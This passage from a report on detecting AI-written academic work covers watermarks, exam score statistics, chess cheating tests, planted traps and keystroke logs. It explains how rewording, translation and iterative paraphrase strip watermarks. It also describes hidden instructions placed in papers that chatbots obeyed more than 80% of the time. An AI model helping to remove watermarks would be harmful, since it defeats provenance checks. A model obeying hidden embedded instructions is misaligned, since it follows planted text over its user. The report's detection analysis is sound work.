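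A detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. If somebody wrote the text without the key, about γT of its T tokens should be green by chance. For a text with g green tokens, the test statistic is

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T),

which measures how many standard deviations the count lies above that expectation. With T = 200 and γ = 0.25, the detector expects 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. A count of 80 gives a z of about 4.9, and fewer than one unmarked text in 100,000 would score that high. If a student rewords the passage and only 58 tokens are green afterwards, z is about 1.3. Roughly one unmarked text in ten would reach that score, so the test no longer says much.

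Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested flagging a text when z exceeds 4, which by the formula gives a false positive rate of 0.003%. At that threshold, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, they detected 98.4% of 200-token passages from a small language model. In most of the passages they missed, the model had little choice of words, often because it was repeating memorised text.

The formula treats each token as independent evidence, but real writing repeats word pairs. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written essay on American politics will contain another green token every time his full name appears. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated pair only once. Even so, *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the z test produces more false positives in practice than the formula predicts.

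### Watermarks that keep the model's probabilities

The green list makes some words likelier than the model would have made them, which can slightly worsen the prose. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a method that avoids this by changing only the source of the randomness. For each possible token i, with probability pᵢ, the key and the preceding words determine a number rᵢ between 0 and 1 that looks random to anybody without the key. The software picks the token with the largest value of

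rᵢ^(1/pᵢ).

Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and an r of 0.5, while "grey" has a probability of 0.4 and an r of 0.7. The values are about 0.31 and 0.41, so the software picks "grey". Over many different contexts it still picks "overcast" 60% of the time, matching the model's probability. But the tokens it picks tend to have a high r, and a detector with the key can recompute the r values and check for this.

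Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in Nature in 2024, uses a tournament to choose each token instead. It draws candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. The key and the previous tokens, usually four, determine whether each candidate gets a 0 or a 1. Candidates meet in pairs, a 1 beats a 0, and ties are broken at random. Further rounds use new digits until one candidate is left. The detector recalculates the digits for every token in a text and averages them. The average should be about one half for unmarked writing and higher for marked writing.

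The tournament also shows why predictable text carries so little signal. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) gives the average of the winner's digit in a single round as 1/2 + (1 − C)/4, where C is the probability that two draws from the model give the same token. With two equally likely words, C is 0.5 and the average is 0.625. If one word has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, C is about 0.98 and the average is 0.505, so the key has almost no influence. The key should not influence facts either. Anthropic points out that the only right word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" is "Mathematica".

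Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) explain in *Watermarks Without Verification* that even when a watermark preserves the probabilities of each answer, using one fixed key makes a model's repeated answers to the same prompt more alike. They also note that SynthID-Text has a stronger setting that distorts the probabilities. In Google's own comparison of nearly 20 million live answers from its Gemini chatbot, users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two freely downloadable models and found that it changed prose no more than a different random seed did.

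OpenAI's system, textGrain, combines the green list with Aaronson's idea. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), a statistical analysis of the method, finds that the combination reduces repetitive output and preserves the model's probabilities, but makes the watermark harder to detect.

### Length and subject

OpenAI has published detection rates for textGrain, with the threshold set for a false positive rate of 1%. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on psychology texts the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. The rate was substantially lower on mathematics. These results are worse than those of the 2023 green list, even though OpenAI allows far more false positives. The 2023 results probably overstate what an examiner can expect today, because that experiment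 used a strong bias and a small model whose next word was presumably less predictable than a current chatbot's.

At 200 tokens, textGrain has the same error rates as the first section's hypothetical method, so more than a third of its positive results would be false at a base rate of 2%. The company could require stronger evidence to get fewer false positives, but it would then miss more marked passages.

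There may be no good threshold for short answers. In the green-list example, 40% of the tokens were green instead of the expected 25%. A 50-word exam answer with the same proportion would have a z of only about 2.8, below the threshold of 4, because z grows with the square root of the length. Watermarks are even harder to detect in programming assignments. When Nemecek and colleagues had their two models write code, detection was close to chance. Code has to be exact to run, so the watermark is mostly limited to comments and arbitrary names.

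### Rewording, translation and other models

In most of these schemes, a token's evidence depends on the token and the h tokens before it, because the detector needs the earlier tokens to reconstruct the green list or the digits. Changing one token therefore spoils the evidence from up to h + 1 tokens. Delbianco and colleagues calculate that if an editor replaces each token independently with probability e, a fraction (1 − e)^(h+1) of the average signal remains. The amount of text needed for equally strong evidence grows with the inverse square of that fraction.

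| Tokens replaced | Signal left, h = 1 | Signal left, h = 4 | Text needed, h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 3 times as much |
| 25% | 56% | 24% | 18 times as much |
| 50% | 25% | 3% | about 1,000 times as much |

If h was 1, replacing about half of the tokens would explain the fall from 80 green tokens to 58 in the earlier example. With a window of four tokens, which SynthID-Text generally uses, replacing slightly less than a quarter would have the same effect. Editors don't change words at random, and a student who rewrites only the introduction destroys less of the signal than the table implies. Still, OpenAI measured a similarly steep fall. According to Rijo, its detector found only 17% of the watermarks after 25% of the words had changed.

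A watermark in a very long text can survive a lot of editing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a 1,000-token text from a strict version of their scheme, in which half of the vocabulary is green and the model never uses a red token. Someone who knows the key and changes 200 tokens in the most damaging way still leaves 600 green ones, which gives a z-score of 6.3. But few undergraduate essays come from such a strict scheme, and a full translation or paraphrase replaces far more than a fifth of the words. Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite.

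Delbianco and colleagues describe a proof by Hanlin Zhang and others that any watermark can be removed, however well it is engineered. In the proof, the attacker has one tool that makes small changes to a text, often without spoiling it, and another that judges whether the result is still good. The attacker makes a change, keeps it if the quality holds, and repeats, without ever needing the watermark's key. If such changes can eventually lead from any good answer to any other, the text ends up as an essentially random choice among good answers, and the watermark is gone.

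These assumptions seem fairly realistic for a student essay, since a second AI model can both reword text and judge it. However, the theorem is about an attacker who persists, and it doesn't estimate how many students would persist. A watermark could catch Carl, who pastes in whatever the chatbot gives him, even if no one without the key could tell AI prose from human prose. This is because the limit that Sadasivan and colleagues proved depends on how much marked text differs from human text, and the watermark increases that difference.

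Carl can avoid the watermark without trying if he uses a model that doesn't have one. The software that picks the tokens adds the mark, so people who run a downloadable model on their own computer can leave it out. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, suggests building the mark into the weights of such models instead. It concludes that no current method meets all of the EU's requirements, partly because marks that survive editing are also easier to exploit. Someone can change what a marked text says without removing the mark, and so falsely attribute the new content to the AI company.

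Each company also has its own key, so a negative result from Anthropic's detector doesn't rule out that Gemini wrote the text. Puccetti proposes a central service that would send a text to every participating company's detector. This would be convenient for examiners, but the false positives would add up. If ten detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of honest essays and their errors were independent, the service would flag nearly 10% of honest essays unless it raised the thresholds.

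### What the law requires

Until recently, companies could decide for themselves whether to watermark text. OpenAI had a working system by 2024 but did not release it. The Decoder (2024) reports that the company considered the watermark trivial to bypass by translating the text or rewriting it with another model, and worried that watermarking would unfairly affect non-native speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their English.

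Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial. According to Delbianco and colleagues, the marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. AI that assists with standard editing without substantially changing the input or its meaning is exempt, which might cover Ruth's corrections if they were light enough. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

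A voluntary Code of Practice gives providers a recognised way to meet the duty. Nemecek and colleagues report that about 190 organisations had signed it by August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens and make their detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027. They may restrict access to a text detector while its results could mislead people, as long as verified experts with a legitimate need can use it. Delbianco and colleagues found in a simulation that, after ordinary editing, texts near the 200-token threshold may be too short for a firm conclusion, and they recommend that detectors be able to report "inconclusive".

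Article 50(2) binds the AI company, not the student. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains that the Act's separate duty to disclose AI-generated text generally covers only text published to inform the public about certain topics of public interest. A student's obligation to declare AI help still comes from the course rules.

The firm notes that California's transparency rules took effect in the same week as the EU's. As enacted in 2024, the state's AI Transparency Act requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool for checking them. It did not require marks in text. According to CEPA, a policy institute, the United States has no federal watermarking requirement.

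### Who adds watermarks and who can check them

Google has watermarked text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. Anthropic began watermarking text with the Claude models it released after 2 August 2026 and has since added older ones. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models whose text is watermarked worldwide. Text from six of the older models may not carry the watermark reliably if a developer changes certain settings that control how the model chooses words.

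OpenAI has been more cautious. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, from 5 October 2026, describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The company announced watermarks for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU over the following weeks, and let developers elsewhere switch them on for some models. Rijo reports that nothing changed by default outside the EU. An essay that a student in Manchester or Ohio copies from ChatGPT will therefore normally carry no watermark, so failing to find one would be almost no evidence that the student didn't use ChatGPT.

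Most teachers can't check for these watermarks. OpenAI accepts applications for access from approved researchers and expert organisations. Anthropic's detector is in private preview, but educational organisations are eligible, so a university could apply. Google's SynthID Detector was still open only to journalists, researchers and media professionals on a waiting list in May 2026, according to the newsletter writer mvidmar.

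People without the key struggle even to confirm that a model has a watermark. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) repeatedly gave Claude models a string of digits and asked them to complete a sentence with one of four fruits. A watermark should make a model choose certain fruits more often after certain digits. A published version of this test detected no watermark in ten attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. In a redesigned test, the share of answers naming the fruit the model chose most often varied by 57 percentage points on Fable 5.1 depending on the final digit, compared with 7 and 12 points on two Claude models that did not yet have watermarks.

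This looks like a watermark, but Fable had refused 44% of the requests, at rates that varied by digit, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An unmarked open model also produced a swing of 59 points. Better evidence came in November, after Anthropic had listed the two comparison models, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, as marked. Sonnet 5's swing had risen from 12 points to 47, in a pattern closely matching Fable's, but Haiku 4.5 still showed no clear effect. Desyatirikov concludes that a watermark is the most plausible explanation for Fable's behaviour, but that only Anthropic's own detector can determine whether a response carries one.

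### Involvement and authorship

If a university gets access to the detector and finds a watermark in a student's essay, that is evidence that the model chose some of the words. Anthropic says it cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Likewise, *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (Davalos and Zhang, 2026) says that a student who hands the whole task to a model and lightly edits the result leaves the same mark as one who really collaborates with it.

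The strength of the signal doesn't show how much of a text an AI wrote. More AI words should mean more green tokens, but different histories can give the same count. Suppose an essay has 800 tokens, with γ = 0.25 and marked text that is 40% green on average, as in the first example. An unmarked essay would have about 200 green tokens. If Carl copies half of the essay from a chatbot and writes the rest himself, the expected count is 260 and z is about 4.9. He gets the same result if he copies all of it and rewords it until half of the extra green tokens are gone. Ruth also gets this result if she writes the whole essay and then accepts a chatbot's rewording of every second sentence.

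If Ruth asks only for corrections to grammar and punctuation, however, nearly all of the words remain hers, and Anthropic says the changes might be too few to register. A watermark test may therefore be less likely to flag her work than the detectors that flagged many of Karr and colleagues' reworded abstracts. But many people ask a chatbot to "improve" a draft, and it may then replace most of their sentences. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that communications staff could put an AI watermark in their own press releases just by having Claude clean up or translate them.

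A watermark can be a misleading guide to who did the work in an essay. A student who works out an argument in Portuguese and has Claude translate it hands in a fully watermarked essay, because Claude chose every English word. Another student asks Claude for a thesis, an outline and the main objections, then writes the essay in her own words. The watermark test would probably detect nothing in her essay, although on a history course she has left much more of the assessed work to the AI than the first student did.

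## Scores and answers that do not fit the candidate

An examiner without a watermark to test for can still ask whether a result is believable. A student with a poor record may suddenly hand in perfect work, or dozens of students may take the same strange step that a chatbot takes. Some examiners also plant traps that are likely to catch only people who use AI. These methods do not depend on prose style, so they work for mathematics and even chess. But the evidence is often much stronger for a whole group than for any one person.

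### The Brown University midterm

Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, normally holds his exams in a classroom. After a gunman killed two students and wounded nine on campus in December 2025, he let his advanced class on welfare economics take the midterm at home, with no time limit and no books allowed. The class had 86 students, though he had never taught more than 30 in the course before.

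Serrano had made the March midterm harder than usual, but the average was 96 and forty students scored 100. *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* (Gioino, 2026) gives a range of 65 to 80 for earlier averages, while *After AI cheating concerns* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2026) gives 65 to 85. One question had a short, direct proof, but ChatGPT gave a convoluted argument by contradiction, and Serrano's graders found the same argument in dozens of exams. Serrano also told the Herald that students who often studied together handed in "absolutely identical" answers and lost points on the same questions.

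Serrano then announced that the final would be in person, and that the midterm would count only if the two sets of scores had roughly the same distribution. The Next Web reports that 18 students dropped the course and nine more skipped the final. The other 59 averaged 48.6, the lowest result in the course's history, and 19 of them failed. Serrano voided the midterm and made the final worth 80% of the grade.

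In *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* (Svrluga, 2026), Serrano calls it "basically impossible" to explain the data without massive cheating. This seems right. Unlimited time would have helped honest students, but probably not enough to raise the average on a harder exam to 96. The take-home format may have attracted weaker students, which would make that average even harder to explain. The departures are also hard to explain innocently. Of the 27 students who left or skipped the final, 22 had perfect midterms, compared with 18 of the 59 who stayed. If leaving were unrelated to having a perfect score, the chance of finding at least 22 perfect scores among those 27 students would be about 1 in 100,000. Some students may have left because they dreaded an exam room after the shooting, but that doesn't explain why most of those who left had scored 100.

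It is much less clear how many students cheated, or how many of those used AI. Serrano estimates that at least 50 did. The fall from 96 to 48.6 doesn't confirm that number, because the final had a three-hour limit and the students attracted by a take-home exam might have done badly on any in-class exam. The identical answers suggest that some of the cheating may have been ordinary collaboration.

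The scores prove even less about individual students. TechSpot's *Professor's chart exposes the scale of AI cheating in college exams* suggests that only two students probably worked without AI, one who scored 95.5 and then 95, and another who scored 55 and then 59, but the scores don't justify that conclusion. An honest student could score 90 with unlimited time and 60 in a hard three-hour exam, and nobody with 100 on the midterm could have improved. The student who scored 95 in the classroom might also have used ChatGPT at home without needing it. The most suspicious scores belong to three students who, according to The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent*, got 100 on the midterm and zero on the final, but even they might have given up and handed in blank papers.

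The convoluted proof is better evidence against individuals, but its strength depends on how often students think of it themselves. Suppose that 60% of the cheats copied it from ChatGPT and 5% of the honest students found it unaided (both figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is then 12. If 50 of the 86 students cheated, the odds that a particular student cheated rise from 50:36 to about 17:1 if that student gave the proof, a probability of 94%. About 32 students would have given the proof, and about two of them would be innocent. Serrano could estimate the rate among honest students by setting the same question in a supervised exam, and run the question through ChatGPT many times to see how often the proof recurs.

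After Serrano went public, Brown's academic code committee asked for a separate complaint against each student, with copies of the exams. The Decoder quotes him as calling this "ridiculous". His frustration is understandable, but the committee has to decide whether a particular student broke the rules, and the class average can't show that. The average was enough reason to void the midterm, because the marks were no longer good evidence of anyone's ability. The rule was at least clear in this case, because the exam was closed-book and students had signed an integrity pledge. In Brown University's *Q&A* (2026), the university's associate provost for AI says that more than half of the syllabi a committee studied did not mention AI.

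### How chess measures an unlikely performance

Serrano had to judge from experience how unlikely his students' scores were, but chess officials can calculate how unlikely a player's moves are. A phone running chess software, called an engine, can now beat any human player, so a player who secretly consults one will tend to choose the moves the engine ranks highest. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, built a model that predicts how often honest players choose those moves.

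A player's rating is a number based on past results. In Regan (2025), in *Prof. Regan’s statistical system explained*, the expected match rate with one engine rises from 39% for a player rated 1400 to 50% at about 2100 and 61% at 2800. A quick screening test compares players with these broad averages. The full test takes hours per game and gives a probability to every legal move in each position, for a player of that rating. If pᵢ is the probability of the engine's favourite move in position i, the expected number of matches is the sum of the pᵢ. In its simplest form, the test statistic for M matches is

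z = (M − Σpᵢ) / √(Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)).

Suppose a player faces 300 positions and the model predicts that the player's move will match the engine's in 55% of them, roughly what the averages imply for a rating of 2400. The expected number of matches is 165, with a standard deviation of √(300 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 8.6. If the player matches the engine 201 times, that is 36 more than expected, so z is 36/8.6, or about 4.2. An honest player would match the engine at least that often about once in 70,000 such samples.

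The result depends heavily on the positions. If many of them had an obvious best move, and the model therefore predicted 60% matches, the same 201 matches would give a z of only 2.5. Regan says that this is the most common finding of the full test, which often brings a suspicious screening score back to normal. The Spectrum, the student newspaper at Buffalo, gives the example of a game in which the American grandmaster Hans Niemann matched the engine on 71% of moves. That is about ten percentage points more than usual for a player in the class of world number one Magnus Carlsen, but the model had projected 69% for that game.

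Besides counting matches, Regan tests how often the player picks a move equal in value to the best one, and how much the player's mistakes worsen their position. He combines the three results into a single z-score.

The *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) of FIDE, the international chess federation, set out how officials may use that score. The table lists the regulations' thresholds and the share of honest performances that would exceed each one if z follows a bell curve.

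| z-score | Use under FIDE's rules | Honest performances above it, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | May support other evidence | about 620 |
| 4.25 | Enough alone for online chess | about 1.1 |
| 5.00 | Enough alone for chess in person | about 0.03 |

A player who exceeds either of the two higher thresholds is presumed to have cheated and has to rebut that presumption in disciplinary proceedings. FIDE also treats a complaint as "manifestly unfounded" if it is based solely on the unsupported assumption that somebody is playing too well for their rating, and repeated or damaging accusations of this kind can lead to disciplinary action against the accuser. By this standard, a teacher's report would be unfounded if it were based only on an essay seeming too good for the student.

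### Looking at many candidates

A one-in-70,000 result isn't proof of cheating if officials have examined 100,000 performances, because they should expect one or two honest players to have a z of 4.2 or more. Statisticians call this the multiple-comparisons problem. According to Regan, events that award FIDE prizes produce nearly 100,000 player results a year. Silver, writing for the chess site ChessBase, reports Regan's more extreme example that a million online games a day will produce a one-in-a-million result every day.

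The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false accusation in 100,000 tests below 5%, officials would need a threshold that each honest player has at most a 0.0000005 chance of exceeding, a z of about 4.9. FIDE's threshold of 5.00 for in-person chess is slightly stricter.

Online officials can use a lower threshold because cheating is far more common online. Regan puts the rate at about one in 50 online, but one in 5,000 to 10,000 in person. If the threshold for in-person chess were 4.25 and one player in 10,000 cheated, about one in ten flagged players would be innocent, even if the test caught every cheat.

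All of this relies on the bell curve being accurate for very rare results, which is difficult to check. In 2023 Regan's screening test gave a player rated in the 1400s, who scored only four points out of nine, a result equivalent to a z of 5. If this player was honest, as Regan seems to think, an event that supposedly happens once in 3.5 million results occurred among roughly 100,000. The screening test is cruder than the full one, and Regan doesn't allow officials to convict on it, but examiners who use home-made formulas should allow for the same kind of error.

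Searching for suspicious details makes the problem worse. An engine's top move changes as it searches deeper, so an accuser who counts a match at any depth will find too many matches. An accuser can also pick the one stretch of a game that happens to fit. Regan avoids both biases by running the engine to a fixed depth on nearly the whole game. Serrano's graders took a similar risk because they were already suspicious when they noticed a strange proof. His comparison with the final was less open to hindsight bias because he had announced it in advance.

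The best-known dispute over such statistics began in 2022, when Carlsen alleged that Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he admitted. Chess.com then published a 72-page report that concluded Niemann had "likely cheated" in more than 100 online games, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A top expert on chess cheating explains* (2022). Regan analysed two years of Niemann's games and, in Silver's account, found no reason to suspect him, even online. Yet Time reports that Regan largely endorsed the Chess.com report and objected when Niemann's lawsuit suggested otherwise. The findings may not conflict, because they may cover different games. A normal z-score can't clear a player completely, because someone who consults an engine for only two or three critical moves in a game barely changes the total number of moves that match the engine's.

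*Predictive Modeling and Fraud Detection in Chess* (Regan, 2017), a set of slides, lists correct answers on an exam as another use for this kind of model. Large testing companies could probably build one, because they know how difficult each question is for candidates of each ability. A university teacher would struggle to do the same. A chess rating may summarise hundreds of games, and each game provides dozens of moves to test, but Serrano had only a handful of answers from each student and no comparable rating.

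### Planted traps

A trap avoids the hindsight problem because the examiner chooses the suspicious feature before anybody answers. Examiners usually hide an instruction in the assignment where a person won't see it but a chatbot will read it. In July 2026, a professor at Alcorn State University caught 32 of 35 students this way on a midterm because their answers contained the irrelevant word "Madagascar", according to OECD's *Mississippi Professor Uncovers Widespread Student Cheating via AI Detection Trick* (2026), an AI-generated summary.

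Hardly anyone would write that word by chance, but an honest student could still be caught in other ways. A screen reader might read the hidden line aloud to a blind student, who could take it for part of the question. If the course allows Ruth to use a chatbot to correct her English and she pastes in the question along with her draft, the chatbot may insert the word into an essay she wrote herself.

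The organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, used a more careful trap on their peer reviewers in 2026. Some reviewers had agreed not to use language models. In every paper those reviewers received, the organisers hid an instruction to include two particular phrases in the review. A computer drew each pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The trap flagged 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban. The organisers deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the flagged reviewers, which also penalised any co-authors.

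Choosing the planted phrases at random protects reviewers whose natural style resembles a chatbot's. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, proves limits on false flags without assuming anything about how people write. Suppose an honest review contains seven of the 170,000 phrases. The probability that both planted phrases are among them is (7/170,000)², or about 1.7 in a billion. If all 53,000 reviews were like this, the chance of at least one false match would be about 0.00009. The organisers calculated a similar figure, 0.0001.

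For a shorter list of phrases, the Bonferroni correction can make a trap useless. One of Rao and colleagues' versions plants one of 1,200 possible opening phrases, so an honest reviewer who happens to use one of them has a 1 in 1,200 chance of matching the planted one. With 10,000 reviews and a 5% limit on the risk of any false flag, the correction requires a chance of 1 in 200,000, so the organisers could never flag anyone. Rao and colleagues instead count how many reviews contain any listed opening, before checking which one was planted in each paper. If only 60 do, the expected number of chance matches is at most 60/1,200, or 0.05, and the organisers can flag every match within the 5% limit. If too many do, the method excludes some reviews or phrases until the limit holds.

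These guarantees cover only matches that happen by chance. A reviewer who noticed the hidden text might quote it in a complaint, so people at ICML checked every flagged review by hand. The organisers concluded from a match only that the reviewer had used a language model at some point, and did not judge the reviewer's intentions or the quality of the review.

The trap missed most AI use. It was widely known for almost the entire review period, and the organisers expected it to catch mainly people who gave the paper to a chatbot and pasted the answer. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed reviewers afterwards, leaving out those who had been caught. Among respondents working under the ban, 22.5% admitted using a language model. If these respondents were typical and wrote about five reviews each, the conference average, the trap caught roughly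 one in five AI users in this group. Other reviewers were allowed to use AI to understand papers and polish their prose, and 91.5% of them said they did. The trap flagged only 2.9% of that group's reviews.

NeurIPS also hid instructions in papers in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) gives "The claims of the paper" as one of the planted phrases. Many honest reviewers could write that, so it would be weak evidence on its own. One reviewer, Sören Auer, saw the hidden text when he converted a paper to another file format, and he rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted it. He withdrew the rejection after finding the same thing in a second paper. He also objects that traps treat reviewers as suspects and damage trust. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, says that researchers there overwhelmingly supported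 it because they were tired of pasted reviews. Both could be right, but Auer's mistake shows that a trap can also hurt innocent authors.

### Estimating the share of AI use in a group

An institution that only wants to know how common AI use is doesn't need to identify anybody. If it knows how often a clue appears in human work and in AI work, it can estimate the share of AI work in the whole collection:

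share = (observed rate − human rate) / (AI rate − human rate).

Suppose a word favoured by chatbots appears in 10 of every 1,000 human reviews and 50 of every 1,000 AI reviews, and a conference finds it in 14 per 1,000. The estimated share of AI reviews is (14 − 10)/(50 − 10), or 10%. With 50,000 reviews, random variation puts the range at roughly 7% to 13%. But the word would be poor evidence against a particular reviewer, because nearly two-thirds of the reviews containing it would be human. Researchers get more precise estimates by combining many words. Liang and others, cited by Kim and colleagues, used a method of this kind to estimate that language models had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the review text at several computer science conferences.

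The main danger is that people's habits change. If human reviewers have picked up the word from reading chatbot prose and now use it in 12 of every 1,000 reviews, the estimate falls from 10% to about 5%. A larger sample doesn't help, because it only makes the observed rate of 14 per 1,000 more precise.

ICML's trap gives a more reliable estimate of a narrower behaviour, because almost nobody would write both planted phrases by chance. In tests before the conference, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. If the rate was 80% for the actual reviews, the 1.5% flagged would imply that reviewers pasted largely unedited AI text in about 1.9% of those written under the ban. The detector Pangram rated only 52% of a sample of those reviews as human, but it also reacts to AI polishing, whereas the trap works only if the paper itself is given to a chatbot. Some of Pangram's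 flags may also have been mistakes, or may have come from grammar checkers that the policy tolerated.

Kim and colleagues partly avoided this uncertainty by randomly assigning reviewers who had accepted either policy to one of the two, then comparing their reviews of the same papers. Pangram rated 48.2% of reviews as human under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy. If its error rates were the same in both groups, false flags alone can't explain the difference of 12.8 percentage points, and missed AI text would make the difference look smaller. Under that assumption, the ban reduced AI involvement in the text by at least 12.8 points, give or take about 6 for sampling error. The result shows that the conference's rule had an effect, but not how much AI use remained.

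## Records of how the work was produced

A process record is a log of the keystrokes, pastes and revisions that went into a piece of work. It can sometimes show what one student did, which statistics about a whole class can't. If Ruth and Carl had both written in a program that kept such a log, Ruth's would show days of drafting before a chatbot corrected her English, while Carl's would show a finished essay pasted in all at once. Text detectors and watermarks can't reliably distinguish these two cases. A log is much weaker evidence when a student types every word, because people can type text they didn't compose.

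### What the logs contain

The most detailed record is a keystroke log, which stores the time of every key press and release. A word processor's revision history stores successive versions of a document, so it shows what changed between saves but not the rhythm of the typing. Programming editors can also record telemetry, such as which AI suggestions the programmer accepted.

Provena, an extension for a popular code editor, is one of several tools that make these logs readable for teachers. *I never knew what Provena did* (Tran, Brown and Price, 2026) describes how an instructor can replay how a file was written and see which parts the student typed, pasted or edited in another program. *Editrail* (2026) presents a similar tool that also saves the student's conversation with the editor's AI assistant. The saved conversation is better evidence of how the student used AI than any typing pattern,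 but the tool can't record conversations with a chatbot on the student's phone.

To compare thousands of sessions, researchers reduce each log to a few numbers that describe bursts, pauses, deletions and the share of the text that appeared in a single step. They usually define a burst as a run of typing that ends when the writer pauses for two seconds or more. The product-process ratio is the length of the final text divided by the number of characters the writer produced, including those later deleted, so someone who types 2,000 characters and deletes 400 of them has a ratio of 0.8.

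The number of pastes in a record can depend heavily on how a paste is defined. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) counts any edit that inserts more than two characters, including an AI suggestion that the student accepts with one key. A panel that hears of "40 pastes" needs to know whether they were paragraphs or single words.

### Telling composing from copying

Some writing platforms block pasting, so AI text has to be typed in. Davalos and Zhang cite a 2024 experiment in which Crossley and others distinguished original essays from copied ones with 99% accuracy. Paid participants wrote 500 of the essays before ChatGPT existed, and other participants then retyped them. The copyists typed straight through, inserting an average of only 11 characters into text they had already typed, while the original writers inserted 308. The writers also deleted far more.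 Their average product-process ratio, the length of the final text divided by the total number of characters typed, was 0.82, compared with 0.95 for the copyists.

The classifier mislabeled three of 300 test essays, including some original essays whose writers had paused for a long time and then revised almost nothing, as a student who plans in her head might. The test included only 150 original essays, so the false positive rate could be as high as about 4%. The copyists also had no reason to hide their copying.

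Students who reword AI text as they type are harder to detect. *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (Mehta, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 90 participants, mostly students on a course about language models. They first answered two questions unaided, then used a chatbot in a second session and paraphrased its output. The paper reports F1 scores, the harmonic mean of the catch rate and the positive predictive value. Two classifiers that had scored at least 97% on easier comparisons, with the same keyboard or the same typist, scored about 76% on the paraphrased answers, while a neural network scored 87%.

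An F1 score of 76% would be poor in a real class. Suppose the catch rate and the positive predictive value were both 76% in a test with equal numbers of assisted and unaided sessions. The false positive rate would then be 24%, and in a class where 20% of students had assistance, more than half of those flagged would be innocent. The 76% may also be too high, because the unaided session always came first and practice may explain some of the difference in typing.

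### Delegation and collaboration

Davalos and Zhang asked whether a log can show how heavily somebody relied on AI, in programming as well as prose. They used three public datasets:

- CoAuthor has 1,447 sessions in which 63 crowdworkers wrote stories and essays and could insert suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model.
- RealHumanEval has editor records from 243 participants who did short programming tasks, many of them with AI help. Of these records, 219 were long enough to classify.
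- The third dataset has 5.1 million keystrokes from 487 students on an introductory programming course in 2019, before chatbots could have helped them.

No public dataset shows people pasting in a whole AI answer and lightly editing it, so Davalos and Zhang simulated 400 writing sessions and 150 programming sessions of this kind. In the simulated writing, one to three pastes made up 90% to 98% of the document, and edits then changed 3% to 12% of the characters at a pace taken from a real writer.

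In the real sessions, AI text tended to arrive in larger pieces than the person's own. In prose, AI insertions averaged 68 characters and the writer's own bursts averaged 36. In code, the intervals between snapshots added an average of 188 characters when they included AI help and 51 when they didn't. Among the 2019 students, only 0.2% of the records contained an insertion of more than 100 characters. But ordinary AI use still looked much more like unaided work than like the simulated delegation, as the medians and F1 scores show.

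| Davalos and Zhang's results | Little or no AI | Ordinary AI use | Simulated delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: largest burst, in characters | 242 | 167 | 1,477 |
| Writing: long pauses per 100 events | 1.5 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| Code: largest single change, in characters | 167 | 354 | 685 |
| Code: share of insertions in the largest change | 8% | 8% | 82% |
| F1 of the classifier, writing | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.998 |
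| F1 of the classifier, code | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.997 |

The classifier mistook one of the 1,447 real writing sessions (0.07%) and one of the 219 real programming records (0.46%) for delegation. These error rates are very low, but Davalos and Zhang simulated the delegation, with nearly all the text arriving at once. They acknowledge that this design partly explains why the classifier could separate delegation from real work. When they made the simulated delegation harder to spot, the catch rate fell to 82.5%. These results don't show what share of real students who delegate their coursework the classifier would catch.

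The false positive rates come from real people, but they were crowdworkers and volunteers doing short tasks. One error in 219 is also consistent with a true error rate of up to about 2.5%. A simpler rule flags any writing session with a burst of more than 511 characters. It catches 97% of the simulated delegation and wrongly flags 1.7% of the real sessions. If it did equally well on real coursework, and 2% of sessions were delegated, 46% of its flags would be false.

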